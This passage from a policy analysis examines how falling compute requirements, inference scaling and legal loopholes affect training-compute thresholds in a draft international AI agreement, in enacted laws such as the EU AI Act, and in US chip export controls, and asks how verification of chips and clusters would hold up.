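Policy documents rely heavily on this study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes its threefold rate from the study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold and cites a single 2024 study. Agreement among such documents therefore adds little independent evidence.

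The estimate also has known weaknesses. It covers only pre-training, and it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, concedes that this assumption is clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

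### Higher estimates

Models soon score close to the maximum on most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. To convert ability into compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes models of several sizes built by the same methods, so comparing them shows how much ability increases with compute. They attributed the gains among leading models that extra compute didn't explain to better methods and data.

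The central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, but it varies a lot by Llama generation. The two older generations imply fourfold and fivefold falls, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. Across all three, the uncertainty ranges from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, got a still higher figure by measuring catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) groups models by ability and fits a line to each group's training compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, but the average is close to 60-fold because a few lines are very steep. Epoch AI reports Scher's overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

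Trend lines through so few points can mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the compute and performed about as well. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Ho's own best guess in 2026, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next.

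### Lower estimates

Experiments give much lower rates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7 times.

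The large gains came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer and from better balancing model size against the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was the 2023 level on the growth trend for notable models but far below that year's largest runs. At that level, the two changes accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. For small training runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only about twentyfold.

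The experiments stop near 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of that 2023 level, so the totals depend on the trend lines staying straight far beyond the tested range. They also leave out post-training and most improvements in data.

In a later experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed twelvefold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined rate was 1.57-fold a year, with a margin of error of 1.49 to 1.65. Patel and Han expect the rate to be higher for leading models, because their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and some improvements only help at larger scale.

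Some critics doubt that algorithmic progress has a steady rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this progress into kinds and points out that some have a ceiling. For example, engineers can tune a program to a particular chip only so far, though they have to start again when the chip changes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the evidence. It gives half the weight to the fall in compute needed to run models at a fixed score and divides the other half among three estimates based on training. The result is about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5.

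The low and high figures partly measure different things. A rate from small experiments shows how much someone with few chips gains from better methods. The catch-up rate shows how little compute others need to repeat a leader's results, helped by the leader's published methods and data that its models produce. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a limit in a pre-drafted agreement, because developers not bound by any agreement will keep building larger models until governments adopt the text.

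### What the rates mean for a limit of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose drafters choose a limit C0 to keep developers below a certain ability, and the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor r each year. After t years, the limit that stops the same ability is

C(t) = C0 / r^t

With r = 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP chosen in late 2025 must fall to 10^24 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^22, by late 2028. It reaches 10^22 in early 2030, when 3^t = 100 and t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

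| Fall in compute needed each year | Limit in late 2026 | Limit in late 2028 | Years until 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 6.4 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 10.2 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded) | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
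| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 |

The MIRI draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Once the ban has to start at that level, it would replace the band of supervised training between 10^22 and 10^24, and inspectors would have to look for runs that now need no approval. The cap on unmonitored chips would also have to come down. At a tenfold annual rate, the ban would reach 10^22 in late 2027, about two years after MIRI published the text.

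A schedule of automatic cuts would help only if its drafters guessed the rate well. If a treaty lowered its limit threefold each year while the true rate was tenfold, the limit after three years would be 37 times too high. If the true rate was 1.57-fold, the limit would be seven times too low and would ban harmless work. Because these errors compound, a schedule needs an early review more than it needs a precise starting rate.

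The formula also assumes that r is constant and the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that r varies with scale, and they show that the measured rate also depends on the starting point. Compared with the LSTM, a series of ever larger modern transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. Compared with a slightly older transformer, the same models show a constant twofold advantage and no yearly gain. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would remove the part of the trend that came from growth in size, but not sudden jumps, since developers could immediately apply a new design at the permitted size.

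### Ability that training compute does not capture

Most of these estimates cover pre-training, but developers now get much of their progress from other sources. One is post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. OpenAI and others used this to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports an estimate that, on some benchmarks, the first of these did as well as an ordinary model with ten times the training compute.

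OpenAI's recent models show that ability can rise even when training compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the common scale of Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about equal to a year of progress among leading models. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, which scores 1.77.

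If that is right, OpenAI gained 0.88 points without a new pre-training run. Ho and colleagues' conversion makes this equivalent to roughly 190 times as much training compute. The conversion is very uncertain, and the result ranges from about 80 to 1,500 times depending on the choice of Llama generation alone. Post-training also used an unknown amount of compute, and the newer models use more compute when they answer.

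Outsiders can track the abilities of 2026's leading models much better than their training compute, which developers often keep secret. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in an index, and its top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 137, and GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in September 2026. Ho writes that abilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. This is a problem for a treaty that uses training compute as a proxy for ability, because the same amount of compute then produces a stronger model each year.

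Heavier use of inference adds a further gap. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a gain of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten. Ord bases the 0.7 on studies that found values between 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

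Many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more computing doesn't help. Extra inference works best on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. It also makes every answer more expensive, so an actor could afford a 10,000-fold increase only for a few important tasks. But that expense offers little protection if the concern is a single dangerous task, and laboratories have been increasing the amount of inference they can use before reaching a plateau. OpenAI demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times as much inference as its smallest reasoning model had used.

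Ord considers adding inference to the threshold but notes that the limit would then apply to how each user runs a model, whereas a training limit applies to the model itself, which is either above or below the line. As a possible fix, Ord suggests a high limit for all models plus a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would be more complicated, and inspectors would need a test for which models benefit.

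Developers also use inference to make training data. They can have a large "teacher" model produce worked solutions, then train a smaller model on the best ones, which is called distillation. In one early case, a small language model kept 97% of its teacher's ability while using about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that researchers normally count only the small model's own training. A treaty that did the same would let a developer keep most of the compute out of the regulated total, so it has to specify whether compute spent on generating data counts. Even if that compute counts, the teacher may be an open-weight model that predates the agreement, and its training would not count towards any limit.

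### More models above the same line

Growing budgets, by contrast, will push more and more models over a fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and how many with more than 10^26, the threshold in a US framework on AI exports. In April 2025, about 30 models were above the first threshold and 2 were above the second. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the first (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the second (45 to 148).

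These estimates assume that the world's computing power for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it is used to train models for release, and that this training compute is divided among large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023. The data include only notable models, such as those with many citations or users, so the medians are probably too low, especially for smaller models.

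The assumptions are easier to check than the totals, because an up-to-date count would need training figures that developers often don't publish. Steady growth from the April 2025 counts to the medians would mean about 65 models above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Spending has kept pace with the forecast. According to November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses, their compute grows about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year, respectively. The assumption about how developers divide their compute is weaker. GPT-5 shows that a leading developer may put more of it into post-training and inference, and such a model may stay below a threshold that its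 predecessor crossed.

For a rule that requires reports or tests, a rising count mainly means more work for the regulator. Kumar and Manning therefore also examined a line that moves with the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, so the workload would stay steady. But such a line rises as budgets grow, while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. It would also stop moving under a ban like MIRI's, because nobody could legally train a larger model.

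MIRI's draft ban exempts models that already exist, so the exempt group gets larger and more capable each year the draft goes unadopted. Lowering the limit on new training would not affect these models. The median forecast implies 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and the draft would let people keep using all of them.

### Falling prices are a different trend

News reports often quote much faster rates, but these describe falling prices. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of fivefold to tenfold a year. These are the prices users pay to run a finished model, and they fall because chips get cheaper, sellers cut their margins, and better methods save computation. Tadepalli uses a price breakdown for open-weight models in which hardware accounts for about 1.3-fold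 a year and better methods for about threefold.

Developers can even use more training compute to make a model of the same ability cheaper to run, by training a small model for longer than is efficient or distilling it from a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that spending ten to a hundred times more on training saves about a factor of ten in inference.

A drafter who put the 13-fold rate into the formula for training would conclude that a limit of 10^24 FLOP must fall to about 4.6 × 10^20 in three years, about 80 times lower than with the threefold rate. The price trend does matter for an agreement's rules on use, because it shows how quickly more people can afford to run a capable model, including at the high levels of inference that Ord describes.

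### Would restricting research slow the drift?

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement tries to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, which should make a compute limit last longer. But the restriction starts only when the agreement takes effect. Developers will keep finding better methods until then, and they will still have those methods afterwards. Whoever adopts the text would have to set a new limit when they adopt it, however well Article VIII works later.

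Tadepalli's model gives a rough estimate of what the article could achieve from then on. In the model, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total research done so far doubles. Annual research, measured by staff at leading laboratories, has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If this continued, efficiency would rise about 16-fold in three years. If annual research stayed at its present level, efficiency would rise about fourfold. If annual research fell to a tenth of that level, efficiency would rise about 1.3-fold, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would only need to come down to about 8 × 10^23. The calculation assumes that researchers working in parallel do not duplicate one another's work and that human effort is the only input to research. Under those assumptions, Article VIII could greatly slow efficiency gains, but only if it reduced research sharply.

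Caps on compute would probably slow research too. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on computing, including legal ones, to have this effect if the largest gains appear only in large runs. Small experiments might then fail to reveal which ideas are valuable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reaches a similar view from a review of past advances and some small tests. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post objected that the team had tested only one improvement of the kind that depends on scale, but agreed that less compute would substantially slow research. This supports MIRI's point that a few researchers working in secret on ordinary computers would struggle to confirm a breakthrough whose value appears only at scale.

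Improvements in data are harder to stop. Patel and Han attribute most of the gain from 2019 to 2025 to better text collections, and every model they trained used at most a thousandth of the compute that MIRI's draft allows without approval. Someone could test ways of filtering text without approaching any limit. Article VIII might forbid this, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary data cleaning and sorting. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can tolerate more poor text.

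AI systems that do research could undermine the restriction further, since the draft allows people to keep using existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could speed up algorithmic progress and quickly lower the compute needed for a given ability. In Tadepalli's simulations, such progress fed on itself in 49% of cases, even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli stresses that the underlying data are too uncertain to treat this figure as a probability. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme outcome, but still gives about a 15% chance to 100,000-fold gains in a single year once AI does the research. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then have to fall to 10^19 within that year, and the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform that many operations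 in about ten minutes.

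## Compute and chip limits already written into law

Since 2022, governments have put several limits on AI computing into law. They have dropped two and rewritten a third, but none of these changes was made because of better training methods. If better methods weaken a compute limit as fast as the estimates above suggest, lawmakers should already have had to revise some of these numbers for that reason.

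| Instrument | Limit | How long it lasted | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Reports on models above 10^26 FLOP | Under 15 months | A new president |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Export licences for closed models above 10^26 FLOP | 22 months on the books, never enforced | A new administration |
| EU AI Act, July 2024 | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | In application since August 2025 | Nothing so far |
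| California frontier-model law, 2025 | Duties above 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Nothing so far |
| New York frontier-model law, December 2025 | Duties above 10^26 FLOP | Starts in January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| US chip export rule, October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and speed of links between chips | About 13 months | Chips designed to fall just below it |

### Two American limits that ended with a change of government

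President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report information such as safety test results to the Commerce Department. The department had 90 days to define which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Beyond FLOPs*, a survey of such rules by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes these figures as temporary. The 10^26 threshold was still in use at the end of 2024, eleven months after the deadline. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above it at that time.

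President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP as of April. The limit therefore ended at about the time it would first have applied to a known model, and the Commerce Department never had to decide whether the number still made sense.

The second limit formally lasted longer. In the Biden administration's final week, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The framework also controlled the parameters of advanced models if their developers kept those parameters private. The threshold was again 10^26 FLOP, and the bureau could raise or lower it.

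Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to JD Supra (2025), a legal news service. That same month, the new administration announced it would not enforce the framework. But the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it and noted that it "has never been enforced".

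Those 18 months caused trouble for companies that had to comply. Parts of the framework repeated or reinforced older guidance, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a Morrison Foerster client note, describes doubt about whether those parts still applied. Parties to a treaty could face similar doubt if they quietly stopped applying an outdated limit but left it in the text.

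### The European presumption

The draft of the European Union's AI Act went out of date before it was adopted. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations, and the EU published the Act in July 2024.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, track incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

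Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament or the Council can block such an act, much as they could have blocked the dual-use list in 2025. The Commission had not changed the number by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text still on its website in late November. Parliament and the Council amended other parts of the Act in mid-2026 but did not change the number.

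The clause gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering the same abilities. But if the aim is to single out the leading models, cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from around 20 to around 30 in the first months of 2025. An AI agreement with a similar clause would need to state which aim its threshold serves.

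The Act also allows corrections for individual models when compute is a poor proxy, so the Commission has less need to change the threshold itself. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument has to rest on what the model can do. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule backed by a standard. A treaty body could work the same way, though each decision would be a dispute about a particular country's company.

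These rules rely on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

The Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI were delayed partly because lawmakers left the details for later. The rules depend on technical standards, which the European standards bodies were to write by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, while the crude figure of 10^25 applied on schedule. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which leaves its threshold to safety institutes, could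 stall in the same way. Setting a provisional number that applies until the institutes agree on a better one would avoid this. The American order of 2023 included such a default.

### Revenue, cost and review in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. All developers of such models have some safety and transparency duties, and those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have more, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test spares small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded newcomer with little revenue from the stricter duties, whatever model it trained. It would exempt government laboratories too, so revenue is a poor test for a treaty.

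The law requires the California Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027, whether the definition still fits the technology. This will be the first scheduled review of an enacted training threshold. The department can report that the threshold is wrong, but under the law, changing it may then require new legislation. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall outside it.

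An earlier Californian bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further and let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027. Pistillo and Villalobos also found that its May 2024 version had an unusual clause covering any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The clause would have kept up with algorithmic progress without amendment, but developers would have had to predict their benchmark scores before training. The legislature replaced it with a simple FLOP threshold and a minimum cost.

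New York passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in 2025. The bill that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covers models distilled from a frontier model, which California's law does not mention.

A cost test also goes out of date. MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP implies roughly $100 million for 10^26, so the two tests nearly coincided in 2025. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, $100 million will buy about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028. Because a model must meet both tests to be covered, only the cost test will matter by then. The effective limit will have more than doubled, while the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

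### Chips just below the line

US export controls on chips are the clearest example of technology making a numerical legal limit ineffective. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists new licence requirements for these chips, computers that contain them and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.

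The rule covered chips that were fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data speed mattered because training a large model requires many chips to work together. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of an older chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. Both did the arithmetic for AI as fast as the original chips. DeepSeek used H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that MIRI had in mind when it chose its limit.

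The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the metric in October 2023. It dropped the link speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 and an H800 both reach about 15,800, far above the new limit of 4,800. A second measure, TPP divided by the chip's area, stopped makers from replacing one large chip with several small ones.

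Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. The H20 also has fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on some types of this memory. The government stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 in April 2025 and began to ease its position that summer. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licences for certain chips for China with case-by-case review.

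Navies had treated the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers the same way, but it took them several years to build the ships. The first chip to exploit the 2022 rule was on sale within weeks, because Nvidia only had to slow down part of an existing product. The bureau took a year to respond, and its response still allowed sales of the H20.

The H20 also points to a weakness in MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents, which counts only arithmetic capacity. About 107 H20s have the same arithmetic capacity as 16 H100s but about eight times as much memory, and memory limits how large a model a cluster can run. An undeclared cluster could therefore stay within the cap and be strong at inference, though weak at training. A more robust definition would also count memory and let the technical body add other measures when a chipmaker found a new way around the cap.

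### Renting instead of buying

Both versions of the rule left another gap, unrelated to chip design. The bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From late 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Such a company could still rent those chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

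The United States closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026, four years after the first chip rule. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that operate together count as one. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

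Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or 47 times the size of the cluster that MIRI would leave undeclared. Under MIRI's assumptions about 8-bit arithmetic and idle time, they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which its proposed ban begins, in about 15 days. A customer might also stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the computing they provide to Chinese customers separate.

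The new rule also shows how legal vocabulary can change after a draft is written. Following a presidential order, it uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". An American official who read the rule beside MIRI's draft treaty would find the same term used for ordinary commercial software and for what the treaty bans. MIRI's definition would prevent a legal error, but a hurried government would have to explain the difference to its legislature.

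### Computation that the laws do not count

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to raise a model's ability without crossing a training threshold that counts only its original training. A developer can train a finished model further, use one model to produce another, enlarge a model in stages, or use more compute for inference. They found that the 2023 order left it unclear whether further training counted. Neither the order nor the AI Act settled what happens when a developer builds on a model that is below the threshold.

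Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting the additional work, with allowances for the training compute that each method saves. For example, the United States would count further training once it exceeded 15% of the original amount. The two admit that the allowances are based on experiments designed for other purposes. These figures could become outdated as fast as the threshold, so in a treaty they would belong in an annex.

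Inference is the largest gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Two months later, the American rule on remote access restricted computing power for "training or running" advanced models. That rule limits who may use the hardware and places no duty on the use of a particular model, but it applies to companies that only run models.

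Ansari also rated twenty ways of overseeing inference. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Domestic regulators mostly deal with companies that want to stay in business, whereas a treaty would have to constrain states, the case where these methods are weakest.

### What national law can tell treaty drafters

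Algorithmic progress has not ended any of these limits, but that is weak evidence that compute thresholds stay useful over time. The American order ended before any known model had reached its threshold, the diffusion framework never operated, and the others are too recent to judge. These cases do show that a political change can end a limit long before its threshold goes out of date.

A single government, unlike the parties to a treaty, can also change its rules alone. The Commerce Department rewrote its chip metric in a year without asking China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to respond to the remote-access rule. If the United States and China ran an agreement together, the country whose companies benefited from a gap would have a say in closing it, so repairs would probably take longer.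 Repeal would usually take longer too. An American president could cancel the 2023 order in a day, but leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice.

The EU is the closest of these cases to a treaty, because 27 states have given one body the power to change a number that applies in all of them. So far that body has not changed the threshold, although training methods and the number of models above it have changed a great deal. California at least sets a fixed date for officials to consider whether to change its threshold. A treaty could combine the two by giving a body the power to change the number and requiring it to publish its reasons in any year it doesn't.

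The enacted training thresholds also put less pressure on developers than a treaty ban would. A company that crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to test its model and report on it, which may be less trouble than avoiding the threshold. Only the chip rules blocked sales that a company very much wanted to make, and Nvidia began designing around them almost immediately. MIRI's ban would prohibit training runs above a threshold ten times lower than Europe's, so developers would have much stronger reasons to look for gaps in it than in the enacted thresholds.

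## Whether verification schemes would still work

The parties to an AI agreement would have to check on one another, including on states that may be hiding something. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: finding the AI chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure that chips at known sites do nothing forbidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less compute. They argue that the other two tasks should stay possible for longer because inspectors would control each chip individually.

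*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper linked to the American research institute RAND, proposes six layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps that copy the data chips send one another, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so a scheme is only about as reliable as their work on that task.

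Baker and colleagues designed these layers for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for 60 days perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's ban begins. The scale they target would rise as chips improve, because they doubt that any agreement can hold the world below a fixed amount of compute forever. They want to monitor the leading models while governments prepare defences, whereas MIRI wants to keep AI capabilities down, so its inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller violations as methods improve.

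### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China in general and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Governments would probably do better because they can demand sales records.

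Satellite searches work only if forbidden training needs a large site. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. On MIRI's assumptions about arithmetic and idle time, 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, while California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take them nearly four months. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit as high as California's, but they are already inadequate for MIRI's. The computation chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's survey of possible checks. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would have about four times the computing capacity in three years.

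Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre, and researchers have since reduced the amount of data that distant sites need to exchange. MIRI's survey concludes that a determined state could afford to split a run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, even if this cost 30% more than using one site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that such training will work with little loss, so they design their checks to cover small data centres too.

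The survey recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. States would declare their chips, and inspectors would check a random sample against the register and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start immediately if states let them in. A less intrusive method measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known places, since a quick answer means the chip must be near. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly feasible, although export officials do not yet use it. It helps keep track of declared chips, but it can't find hidden chips that never answer.

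If inspectors tracked every chip made after an agreement began, they would have to search for hidden older chips only once, at the start. Each year a draft goes unadopted adds another year's production to that search.

### The cap on undeclared clusters

MIRI's draft tolerates undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents because they are slow. The time that a cluster needs for a training run is

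time = compute needed / operations per second

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they take about two years (6.3 × 10^7 seconds) to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the same ability needs only 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. The cluster could then finish in about 27 days.

Lowering the compute limit to 3.7 × 10^22 would make that run illegal but no slower. To restore the two-year delay, states would also have to cut the permitted cluster by a factor of 27, to 0.6 of an H100. The table applies the yearly rates from the estimates of algorithmic progress above.

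| Fall in compute needed each year | Time for 16 H100s to reach the same ability after three years | Cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 189 days | 4.1 H100s |
| 2.1-fold | 79 days | 1.7 H100s |
| 3-fold | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 6-fold | 3.4 days | 0.07 of an H100 |
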